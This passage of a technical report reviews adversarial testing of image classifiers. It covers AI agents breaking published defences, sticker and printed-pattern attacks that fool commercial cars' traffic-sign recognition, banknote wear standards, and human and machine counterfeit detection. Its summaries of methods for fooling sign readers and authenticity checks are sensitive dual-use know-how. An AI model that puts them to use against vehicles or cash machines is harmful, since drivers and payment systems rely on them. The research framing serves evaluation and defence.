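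An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image, and has to produce altered images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. Their agent first gets the classifier running, then makes it differentiable so that the attack can use its gradient, tries a one-step attack, and extends that to many steps. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give the latest scores in the conference version of the paper.

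| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Two models scored nearly the same on the exercises, but one scored more than twice as high as the other on real code. In an earlier run, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11. In one failed attempt, the agent replaced a part that blocked the gradient with an invented gradient that was useless for finding errors. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

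These scores date from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do considerably better. In the more recent *Claudini*, agents went beyond applying known methods and devised new attacks on language models that outperformed the existing ones. For a testing laboratory, the cost may matter more than the success rate. Running the 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a laboratory could afford to try an adaptive attack on every new software version, as could a criminal with a copy of the software.

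### The dispute over small pixel changes

Critics object that hardly any real attacker works this way. A forger rarely has the network's parameters and has no reason to stay within eight brightness levels. *Old Tricks, New Models* cites evidence that simple changes made without optimisation can still fool classifiers. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) adds that defences tend to stop one kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one method that the defence doesn't cover.

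Networks trained to resist small pixel changes can also be weaker against other kinds of image damage. In one example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained this way managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Such training does help on average across the standard corruptions. *Auto-ART* describes a comparison of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy over all the attacks was below random guessing.

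Tests with small changes are usually defended on the grounds that they give a lower limit on how vulnerable a classifier is. If an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range fools the classifier on 40% of images, an attacker who can make those changes and others will fool it on at least 40%. A bad result is therefore informative even if real attackers have far more freedom, but a good result is little evidence of how the classifier handles larger or different changes. Limiting the size of the changes also lets testers compare defences on equal terms and keep the images' original labels.

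Testing with small optimised changes assumes that the attacker can make them. Someone who uploads an altered photograph of an identity document controls every pixel. A counterfeiter has to print the changes on paper, and a sensor then has to pick them up. Some attacks survive printing, but differences of a few brightness levels may not. For a banknote machine, testing with a digital attack can therefore overstate the danger from small changes and miss the danger from large ones.

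Authenticity checks raise a further difficulty because the correct answer can change within the limit. A very good reprint that differs from the genuine scan by five brightness levels at every pixel is inside the 8/255 limit, so no classifier can be right on every input within it, as with an oversized certified ball. An attack that started from a scan of the reprint could also turn it into an exact copy of the genuine scan, and the tester would wrongly count its acceptance as an error. To avoid both problems, the limit must be less than half the distance between the genuine and counterfeit scans, which here means at most 2/255. Within that limit, the most useful attack starts from counterfeits and searches for false acceptances, since a forger gains nothing by making a genuine note fail.

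## Physical trials with altered road signs and printed patterns

Researchers have mostly used road signs to study whether attacks still work after being printed and photographed. Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to recognise these signs.

### Why printed changes lose their effect

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main obstacles to physical attacks. Distance, angle and lighting change as the camera moves. The camera may not register a difference of a few brightness levels, and printers reproduce colours inexactly. Digital attacks also usually alter the whole picture, but someone who tampers with a sign cannot change the background.

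Camera blur can easily cancel an attack on the toy authenticity check with the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The attack raised x₁ and x₃ and lowered x₂ and x₄ by equal amounts. If a camera blurs x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, replacing each pair by its average, the increases and decreases cancel out. The altered counterfeit then scores −0.5, the same as the unaltered one through that camera. Lowering x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts would still raise the score after the blur, but only by the size of the change. The original attack raised it by seven times that size in a sharp picture, so a change that works through the blur has to be much larger to have the same effect.

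In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and co-authors showed that some altered pictures still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone from nearly straight ahead. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Jiajun Lu and co-authors argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes in viewpoint. Two groups soon produced attacks that worked from many positions.

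### Optimising over many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view into the search itself. An ordinary gradient attack looks for a pattern that fools the classifier in one picture. Theirs looks for a pattern that does so on average over a large collection of simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

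Here x is the object's original colouring, x′ is the altered colouring, t is a random view from the collection T, and y* is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the two colourings look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. The simulated views vary in camera distance, rotation and lighting, and for physical objects they also include camera noise and printing errors. A wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the colouring.

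In simulation, the classifier assigned 1,000 altered pictures to the class chosen by the attackers in 96.4% of random views on average. For 200 altered 3D models, the average was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in ten. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The experiment proved that printed objects can fool a classifier from many viewpoints, but it tested only two objects and one classifier, to which the attackers had full access.

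### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that a classifier labeled them as speed limit signs. They searched for alterations using both simulated views and photographs of real signs, and they confined the changes to the surface of the sign. Some versions were posters covering the whole sign, and others were black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

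They tested each version in two stages. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, a phone in a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car passed it, at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier labelled it as the chosen speed limit and had recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

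| Classifier | Alteration | Success in the laboratory | Success when driving by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on US signs | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on US signs | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Trained on US signs | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained mainly on German signs | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Each laboratory figure comes from only 15 photographs, so 80% means 12 photographs. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign lined up. With roughly random cropping, the abstract stickers made the first classifier output the intended speed limit in only 70% of pictures and the second in only 60%. The classifiers still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90% and 100% of pictures, respectively.

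A car also needs a program called a detector to find the sign in the scene. Lu and co-authors replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool the standard detectors of the time. Eykholt's group then adapted its method to attack one detector.

The stop-sign experiments compared altered signs only with clean ones. A sign with random stickers of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern and how much from covering part of the sign.

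### Random stickers and well-placed ones

In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested randomly placed stickers, but only in simulation. They trained 11 networks on German signs and pasted pictures of ordinary stickers onto the test images, matching the brightness, contrast and blur. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering up to about 20% of the sign, hardly lowered accuracy. The same kind of stickers lowered it far more when a program chose the most harmful positions, such as over the "3" on a 30 km/h sign.

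The researchers tested three attacks outdoors: the well-placed stickers, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and a printed adversarial patch, which is a conspicuous pattern meant to work wherever it appears. A phone on a dashboard filmed each sign from up to 50 metres away. The table gives the share of frames that the networks still classified correctly.

| Alteration | Share of sign covered | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
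|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Ordinary stickers, well placed | 18% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Method of Eykholt and colleagues | 20% | 29.2% | 67.1% | 100% | 72.0% | 1.1% |
| Printed adversarial patch | 24% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |

The patch covered the most area but had almost no effect. Bayzidi and colleagues concluded that Eykholt's method had worked mainly by hiding important features, and that its special pattern contributed little. Each outdoor test used only two or three networks, and none of the outdoor signs had random stickers. No alteration made the networks misclassify the stop sign, probably because no other sign in the German collection is an octagon or has a word like STOP on it. A classifier is easier to fool when its classes differ only in one small feature, as genuine and counterfeit banknotes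 often do.

### Four commercial cars

Most of these trials attacked networks that researchers had trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead tested commercial systems in four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they used. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which made five pairs of car and sign type.

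Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign. One was by Eykholt's group, and the two later ones are known as SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they optimised each attack against two academic detectors and tried the resulting stickers on the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. On sunny afternoons, they drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

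The cars read every clean sign. The attacks hid the sign in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, and never hid it for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against systems that the attacker couldn't inspect. The earlier rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. Eykholt's method, which had the lowest reported rate at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes, while FTE, which had the highest at 89.8% and had once fooled a commercial car, failed in every run.

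The two averages measure slightly different things. Earlier researchers generally counted single video frames, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. More runs would have been difficult because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and 30 runs each would have taken so long that the daylight changed.

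### Why remembering a sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store signs in memory. To check, they placed a sign in view of a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign in every trial. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars apparently keep a sign in memory until they have passed it.

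Memory makes signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to notice and remember a sign, and let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack works on stretch j. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work on every stretch. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

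With five stretches and a 50% chance of success on each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the three hiding attacks outdoors on academic detectors and used a version of the first formula to estimate the effect of memory.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method, full access | 56.8% | 6.6% |
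| SIB, full access | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, full access | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, no access | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The formula treats the stretches as independent. If a car fooled at 20 metres is likely to be fooled at 15 metres too, hiding a sign is easier than these estimates suggest. Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without a memory for stop signs resisted all six sticker designs, and the only car that the stickers fooled had one.

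### Later trials

The prediction about fake signs has held up so far. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that cars recognize as signs. On two commercial cars, the pictures triggered a false speed limit or "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The team cleared each car's memory between runs. When 121 people were shown pictures like them, only 21% thought the pictures were real signs. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of four cars, so an independent group has yet to confirm the pattern.

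Several trials from 2026 returned to academic models. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, attacked 12 of them outdoors with near-infrared light, which cameras detect but people can't see, and report high success rates at up to 20 metres. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two printed paper bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four networks classified photographs taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Ordinary networks were right in six of 16 cases, and networks trained with the proposed defence were right in 12. The researchers had not optimised the bars against the defended networks, so an adaptive attack might do better.

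Other recent work supports testing the complete system. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool its detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model that outlines objects in the same picture still detected it. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studied pedestrians carrying printed patterns. In several tests, the model often detected a stop sign but the vehicle didn't stop.

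### Dirt, fading and graffiti

Commercial cars can cope with optimised stickers but fail on much cruder changes. *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021) reports a trial in which 17 cars drove past seven new signs on a campus road in Zagreb, once for each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Read correctly | Read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.1% | 5.0% |
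| Red border covered in black | 58.8% | 5.0% |
| Small changes to the symbols, first version | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Small changes to the symbols, second version | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Half covered, or graffiti over the symbols | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |

Some cars don't display no-overtaking signs, which partly explains the low score on unaltered signs. The small changes were deliberate, and one used a piece of black paper to make a 60 look like an 80. When graffiti hides the number, displaying nothing is arguably the right response, much like using a reject class. The wrong readings are more worrying because a driver might act on them.

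Most measurements of the effects of dirt, shadow and fading come from simulation. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) found that simulated shadow reduced detection performance by 16.2%, dirt on the lens by about half, and rain, haze and snow by 48.2% to 74.5%. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), severe loss of colour reduced the accuracy of classifiers that rely on colour by at least 10% but hardly affected those that use only brightness.

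Natural-looking damage can also be an attack. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes a program that learns what weathered signs look like, then searches for a pattern of fading, corrosion and dirt that misleads a classifier. The journal version (2026) reports that the attack also works on physical signs, and that training on images with this kind of damage helps classifiers read signs with real damage. Testers therefore can't assume that a classifier unaffected by ordinary dirt will be unaffected by every pattern of dirt.

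Photographs of real wear are becoming available. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of pictures of signs on English roads, each pairing a reference picture of the undamaged sign with one from a later inspection. The labels include ageing, dirt and vandalism, though only 20 signs are labelled as vandalised. The collection is meant for planning maintenance, but running a classifier on both pictures in each pair would show how much natural wear affects the classifier's predictions.

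### Physical trials on banknote machines

A banknote machine photographs every note from the same distance under its own lamps, so a forger has to allow for far fewer viewpoints than someone who alters a road sign. This makes a printed attack easier. However, the machine may also check infrared or magnetic features, and a pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not affect those checks. Only a physical trial tests the whole process, from ink and paper through the sensors to the decision to accept the note.

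The formula for fake signs also applies to forged notes if a machine returns rejected notes and lets the customer try again. The hypothetical machine with a threshold of 0.674 accepts 4.7% of counterfeits. If every scan gave an independent result, a counterfeit fed in up to ten times would have a 38% chance of being accepted. Repeated scans of one note are probably similar, so the true figure should be lower, but a test that feeds in each counterfeit only once can't measure it.

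Banknote machines work indoors and feed notes automatically, so a laboratory could run each note hundreds of times without the changing daylight that limited the car trials. It would still have few kinds of counterfeit to test, and its results would apply only to the software version it used. Wang and colleagues had to conceal which car they fooled, so outsiders can't check whether a later update fixed the fault. A currency laboratory could avoid this by recording the exact version and repeating the trial after each update.

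## How banknotes wear and how wear affects people who check them

A laboratory that feeds banknotes through a machine has to decide how worn the notes should be. Notes wear in a fairly regular pattern, so a realistic sample of worn notes looks different from randomly damaged ones. Dirt also affects people who check notes by hand, though not quite in the way some central banks had assumed.

### From new to worn out

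*BRAIN2* (Balke, Geusebroek and Markus, 2012) divides the life of a euro note into five stages. Notes wear faster in some countries than in others, but all go through the same stages. In the table, porosity is the rate at which air passes through the paper.

| Stage | Appearance | Stiffness | Porosity | Roughness of the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New | 40 mN | 20 ml/min | 1.8 µm |
| 1 | Crumpled, perhaps with a tear or folded corner | Much as new | Much as new | Much as new |
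| 2 | Dirt on the raised folds | 30 mN | 40 ml/min | 3.0 µm |
| 3 | Heavy dirt on the old folds, loose fibres | 25 mN | 60 ml/min | 3.5 µm |
| 4 | Dirt all over, folds weak enough to tear | 15 mN | 150 ml/min | 4.0 µm |

Handling a banknote shifts and relaxes its cotton fibres without breaking them. Gaps open between the fibres, making the paper softer, rougher and more porous. Most of the dirt is sebum, the natural grease on people's fingers. A finger usually meets the note at about 45 degrees, so a raised fold scrapes grease off the finger. Later the folds shed fibres, which trap more dirt. The softened paper also lies flatter, so fingers reach the areas between the folds. The grease and paper oxidise, turning the note yellowish brown. The old folds are still darker than the rest of the note at stage 4.

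Dirt on a stage 2 note lies mainly along its creases, so a program that tints a scan evenly and adds creases in random places would imitate such a note poorly. Stains, graffiti, holes and folded corners are more accidental and have little to do with a note's age, so a program could reasonably add them at random.

### Measuring dirt

Sorting machines have usually detected dirt by measuring how much light a white part of the note reflects, often around the watermark. The whiteness of new notes varies between manufacturers and over time, so a low reading doesn't always mean dirt. The method also misses changes elsewhere on the note, such as worn ink, dull foil and lower contrast between the print and the yellowing paper. Balke and colleagues instead take colour images of the whole note and measure brightness and contrast in many overlapping rectangles. They also compare yellow with blue, because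 this kind of dirt shows up most clearly in blue light.

The European Central Bank (ECB) defines its limits for dirt by optical density. If a surface reflects a share R of the light, its density is

$$D = -\log_{10} R$$

An increase of 0.06 means the worn paper reflects 10^(−0.06), or 87%, of the light that new paper reflects. For the reference notes that illustrate the limit, central banks measure at least four unprinted points on each side, average each side separately and use the higher average. Each measurement covers a spot 3 mm wide, so dirt on a fold affects the result only if a spot includes it.

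### Twelve defects and their limits

An annex to the *Decision of the European Central Bank of 16 September 2010* lists the defects that can make a note unfit and sets limits for machines that sort notes.

| Defect | A machine should treat the note as unfit if |
|---|---|
| Soil | Density has risen by more than 0.06 (for a €10 note) |
| Stain | It covers at least 9 by 9 mm of unprinted paper or 15 by 15 mm of print |
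| Graffiti | No mandatory limit |
| Missing ink, for example after washing | No figure |
| Tear | It exceeds 4 by 8 mm if vertical, 4 by 15 mm if horizontal or 4 by 18 mm if diagonal |
| Hole | Its area exceeds 10 mm² |
| Missing part | The note has lost at least 6 mm of length or 5 mm of width |
| Repair | Tape covers more than 10 by 40 mm and is over 50 µm thick |
| Crumples | No mandatory limit |
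| Limpness | No mandatory limit |
| Fold | It shortens the note by more than 6 mm or narrows it by more than 5 mm |
| Folded corner | Its area exceeds 130 mm² and its shorter edge exceeds 10 mm |

A round hole of 10 mm² is about 3.6 mm across. The limits for holes and tears apply only to damage that the machine's transport belts don't cover.

In 2012 the ECB took these limits out of the decision, and it now publishes them separately as *Minimum standards for automated fitness checking of euro banknotes*. The limits for holes, tears and corners haven't changed, but those for soil now depend on the series. A first-series €10 note may still be 0.06 denser than a new one, but a second-series note may be only 0.04 denser. Between the two series, the limit also fell by 0.02 for the €5 note and from 0.08 to 0.07 for the €20 note, but rose from 0.04 to 0.07 for the €200 note.

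Trained staff who check notes by hand follow stricter rules. They treat a note as unfit if it has any tear at the edge or any noticeable hole or graffiti. A machine can therefore class a note as fit when a person would class it as unfit, so a laboratory should record which rules it used to label its notes. Machine checks have no mandatory limit for graffiti or crumples, so a machine may return a badly crumpled note covered in pen marks to circulation. Authenticity checks have to recognise such notes as genuine.

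### Checking clean and dirty notes by hand

The ECB says it keeps notes in good condition partly because this helps people detect counterfeits. For the same reason, some national central banks have withdrawn more dirty notes than the rules require, and printing replacements costs money. Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues tested the assumption that better notes help people detect counterfeits for the Dutch and German central banks in *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (2016).

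In the study, 250 consumers and 261 cashiers each received 200 notes, 180 genuine and 20 counterfeit, and were asked to pick out the counterfeits. Half the notes were €20 and half were €50, and all the counterfeits had been in circulation before police or banks found them. About half the participants received a clean set, with an average soil level of 15.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The others received a dirtier set, averaging 33.8. These levels were based on two real countries, one with fairly clean notes and one with dirtier ones. The counterfeits were about equally dirty in every set. Participants sorted five stacks of 40 notes and knew that each stack contained at least one counterfeit.

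| | Consumers | Cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits detected | 79% | 88% |
| Genuine notes called counterfeit (false alarms) | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Average time per note | 6.3 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

Cashiers detected 4.4 percentage points more counterfeits in the clean sets, after the researchers allowed for differences in age, education and other characteristics. Consumers detected 2.8 points more, which could easily be chance. However, false alarms were 1.5 points more common in the clean sets.

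Detection rates varied widely between types of counterfeit. Participants caught 96.5% of the easiest type, a photocopied €20 note, but 73.5% of the hardest, a printed €50 note. People over 60 caught 47.6% of the hardest type. Average detection rates therefore overstate the protection against a forger who picks the hardest type, as they do for machines.

Genuine notes that looked brand new caused the most false alarms. Participants called 14.7% of them counterfeit, compared with 6.5% of all genuine notes. Van der Horst and colleagues, who watched the tests, attribute this mainly to the feel of the notes. New paper is much stiffer and smoother than worn paper. The Dutch central bank's *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020) describes research in which checking notes by both sight and touch worked best. Among notes with at least a little wear, the false alarm rate rose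 by only about three percentage points from the cleanest to the dirtiest.

A machine that relies on cameras can't feel the paper, so it may not have this problem. But training it only on used notes could create a similar one, and a test deck without new notes wouldn't reveal it.

### Sensitivity and bias

A cashier who calls every note counterfeit will detect all the counterfeits, so the detection rate alone is a poor measure of skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates sensitivity, the ability to tell counterfeits from genuine notes, from bias, the general tendency to call notes counterfeit or genuine.

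The theory treats a person much like the hypothetical machine with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, except that the score is the suspicion a note arouses, so counterfeits have the higher mean. A person calls a note counterfeit if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

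$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)}{2}$$

The average rates give a sensitivity of d′ = 0.806 + 1.385 = 2.19 for consumers and d′ = 1.175 + 1.665 = 2.84 for cashiers. The values of c are 0.29 for consumers and 0.24 for cashiers. A positive c means that people in doubt tend to call a note genuine. The hypothetical machine has a d′ of 3 for worn notes, slightly higher than the cashiers' value.

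Van der Horst and colleagues calculated d′ for each person before averaging, which gave higher figures, 2.51 for consumers and 3.06 for cashiers. The order matters because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 100%. If one person detects 61% of counterfeits and another 97%, their average rate is 79%, for which Φ⁻¹ is 0.81, but the average of their separate Φ⁻¹ values is 1.08. The individual figures are approximate. Φ⁻¹ has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so the researchers counted detection rates above 97.5% as 97.5% and false alarm rates below 2.5% as 2.5%. The false alarm adjustment affected 45% of participants.

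### Why clean notes made people more suspicious

Averaged over individuals, sensitivity was 2.84 in the clean sets and 2.74 in the dirtier ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Bias differed more, at 0.14 in the clean sets and 0.29 in the dirtier ones, so people with clean notes needed less suspicion to call a note counterfeit.

A change in the threshold can produce most of the observed differences without any change in skill. Rearranging the formulas gives

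$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad\qquad F = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

If sensitivity is 2.79 in both kinds of set, lowering c from 0.29 to 0.14 raises the detection rate from 86.5% to 89.5% and the false alarm rate from 4.6% to 6.2%. In the experiment, the detection rate was about four percentage points higher in the clean sets, and the false alarm rate was 1.5 points higher. Cashiers with clean notes caught more counterfeits mainly because they were more willing to reject any note, genuine or counterfeit.

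People raised more false alarms in the clean sets even after the researchers allowed for each note's own soil level and whether it looked new, so brand-new notes don't fully explain the extra false alarms. Van der Horst and colleagues suggest that small irregularities stand out among clean notes, whereas no single note looks especially odd in a dirty stack.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest improvement in skill with clean notes. Cashiers' sensitivity was 0.14 higher with them (standard error 0.12), so the data are compatible with a gain of almost 0.4. For consumers, the estimated difference was practically zero.

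Clean notes also helped more at the start. In the first stack, people with clean sets were 4.3 points more likely to detect a counterfeit, but by the third stack the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the dirtier sets, detection rose by about 19 points between the first and fifth stacks, even though participants weren't told which answers were right. The first stack may be the best guide to everyday life because most people have little experience of counterfeits. But participants didn't know at first how common counterfeits would be, whereas shoppers and cashiers have some idea.

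The early results are harder to interpret because the counterfeits happened to be unevenly spread across the stacks. Two of the four dirtier sets each had nine of their 20 counterfeits in the first stack, while no clean set had more than five there. People detected a smaller share of the counterfeits when a stack contained many. The researchers adjusted for this and concluded that it wasn't the main reason for the difference.

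### Earlier experiments

Van der Horst and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. The Bank of Canada commissioned one, published in 2004. The Dutch central bank carried out the other with a research institute, and Jonker, Scholten and colleagues reported the results in *Counterfeit or genuine* (2006). The sensitivity and bias figures below follow from the average rates for consumers.

| Experiment | Counterfeits detected | Genuine notes accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
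|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2004 | 69% | 84% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Netherlands, 2006, before practice | 83% | 82% | 1.9 | -0.02 |
| Netherlands and Germany, 2016 | 79% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 0.29 |

The summary of the 2006 paper gives the detection rate before practice as 88% instead of 83%, which would raise sensitivity to 2.1. The Dutch consumers in 2006 were less able to tell genuine notes from counterfeits than the Dutch and German consumers tested ten years later, but they had a higher detection rate because they were more willing to call notes counterfeit. The table can't show whether people have become more skilled, because the experiments used different notes and counterfeits, and some of the Canadians received training partway through.

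The Canadian experiment also compared clean and dirty sets, and its results agree with the later ones. Clean sets led to more false alarms but didn't affect the detection of counterfeits. Both very new notes and badly worn ones often looked suspicious. The 2006 experiment didn't consider the condition of the notes.

### What a 10% share of fakes does to the results

The bias figures probably depend on how many counterfeits people expect. A third of the notes in the 2006 experiment were counterfeit, compared with a tenth in the 2016 one, and people generally give an answer more readily when it is correct more often. Counterfeits are far rarer in real life. Authorities found 14 in 2025 for every million genuine notes in circulation, according to ECB figures in The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*.

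In the experiment, about half the notes that consumers called counterfeit really were. If consumers kept the same detection and false alarm rates with 14 counterfeits per million notes, they would detect 11 of the counterfeits and wrongly reject about 83,000 genuine notes. Nobody could shop like that. A person who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would set the threshold at

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

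where p is the share of counterfeits. For a consumer with a sensitivity of 2.19, this is 1.0 when a tenth of the notes are counterfeit and 5.1 when 14 in a million are. At 5.1 the consumer would accept practically every note, including nearly all the counterfeits. Real people don't follow this formula exactly, since accepting a counterfeit €50 note costs more than taking a second look at a genuine one. But they are likely to be much less suspicious in a shop than they were in the experiment.

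The participants also knew that every stack contained a counterfeit and spent several seconds on each note, whereas the Dutch central bank describes checking as uncommon in daily life. Many of the German consumers were visitors to central bank events and may have known more about money than most people. Detection rates of 79% and 88% are therefore probably higher than people would achieve in everyday payments.

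The experiment varied only dirt, so it doesn't show how limp paper, tears or folded corners affect people's judgement. Its finding about suspicion also doesn't apply directly to machines, because a machine with a fixed threshold applies the same test to each note regardless of the notes before it. Dirt can still change a note's score, however.

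## Laboratory studies of banknote classifiers

Researchers who test classifiers on banknote images often report accuracy between 99% and 100%. The value of such a score depends mainly on which notes they tested and how they divided the images between training and testing.

### Euro notes that a machine had already recognised

Schulte and colleagues had far more data than most researchers. The cash-machine maker Diebold Nixdorf gave them three data sets of images from machines in use, each with more than 400,000 genuine euro notes. The notes were of ten types, counting old and new series separately. Each type can enter a machine in four orientations, which makes 40 classes. The team retrained only the final layer of Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and kept a tenth of the images in each class for testing.

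After the longest training run on all the available images, accuracy was 100.00% on all three data sets. One had a resolution of only 8 dots per inch, at which a €5 note is about 38 by 20 pixels. Training on only 50 images per class gave about 99.8% accuracy. Telling euro notes apart is evidently an easy task, and a network can do it from images too coarse to show fine print.

With no mistakes in more than 40,000 test notes, the overall error rate is probably below one in 13,000. The error rates for rare classes are less certain. The smallest class had 291 images, about 29 of them in the test set, so its error rate could still be 10%.

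A bigger limitation is that the test contained only notes that the machines' existing software had recognised correctly, so that software would also score 100%. The test shows that the network can match the existing software on these notes, but not whether it recognises more of the notes that the machines reject.

### Adding the rejected notes

Schulte and colleagues then added a tenth of the genuine notes that the old software had rejected, usually because of large folded corners. They also tried foreign objects, such as cheques, other currencies and two overlapping notes. This time the classifier used its reject class, with four thresholds for the network's largest output.

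| Threshold | Genuine notes rejected | Foreign objects accepted as euro notes | Genuine notes put in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9986 | 0.51% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9972 | 0.26% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9932 | 0.12% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9803 | 0.04% | 5 | 3 |

In a test of 40,000 genuine notes, lowering the threshold from 0.9986 to 0.9803 would reduce the number rejected from about 204 to 16. The classifier would then also accept five foreign objects and misread the value or orientation of three notes. If this was the same network that scored 100.00%, all three misread notes must have been among those the old software had rejected, which the first test left out.

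The result for foreign objects is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number tried. Five admitted out of 50 would be alarming, but five out of 5,000 might be acceptable. One foreign object got an output above 0.9972 for some class of euro note, so even an output close to 1 can be wrong when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The team chose the thresholds after looking at the outputs for rejected genuine notes, apparently including some in the test, so a new batch might give slightly worse results.

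Schulte and colleagues tested only recognition and left the detection of counterfeits to a later authenticity check in the machine. But the two steps interact. If the network takes a cheque for a €20 note, the cheque will probably fail the authenticity check, and the machine will then treat it as a suspected forgery instead of handing it back. Some damaged notes that the network newly recognises might also be too damaged to authenticate, a question the team left open.

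### Perfect scores on a few dozen counterfeits

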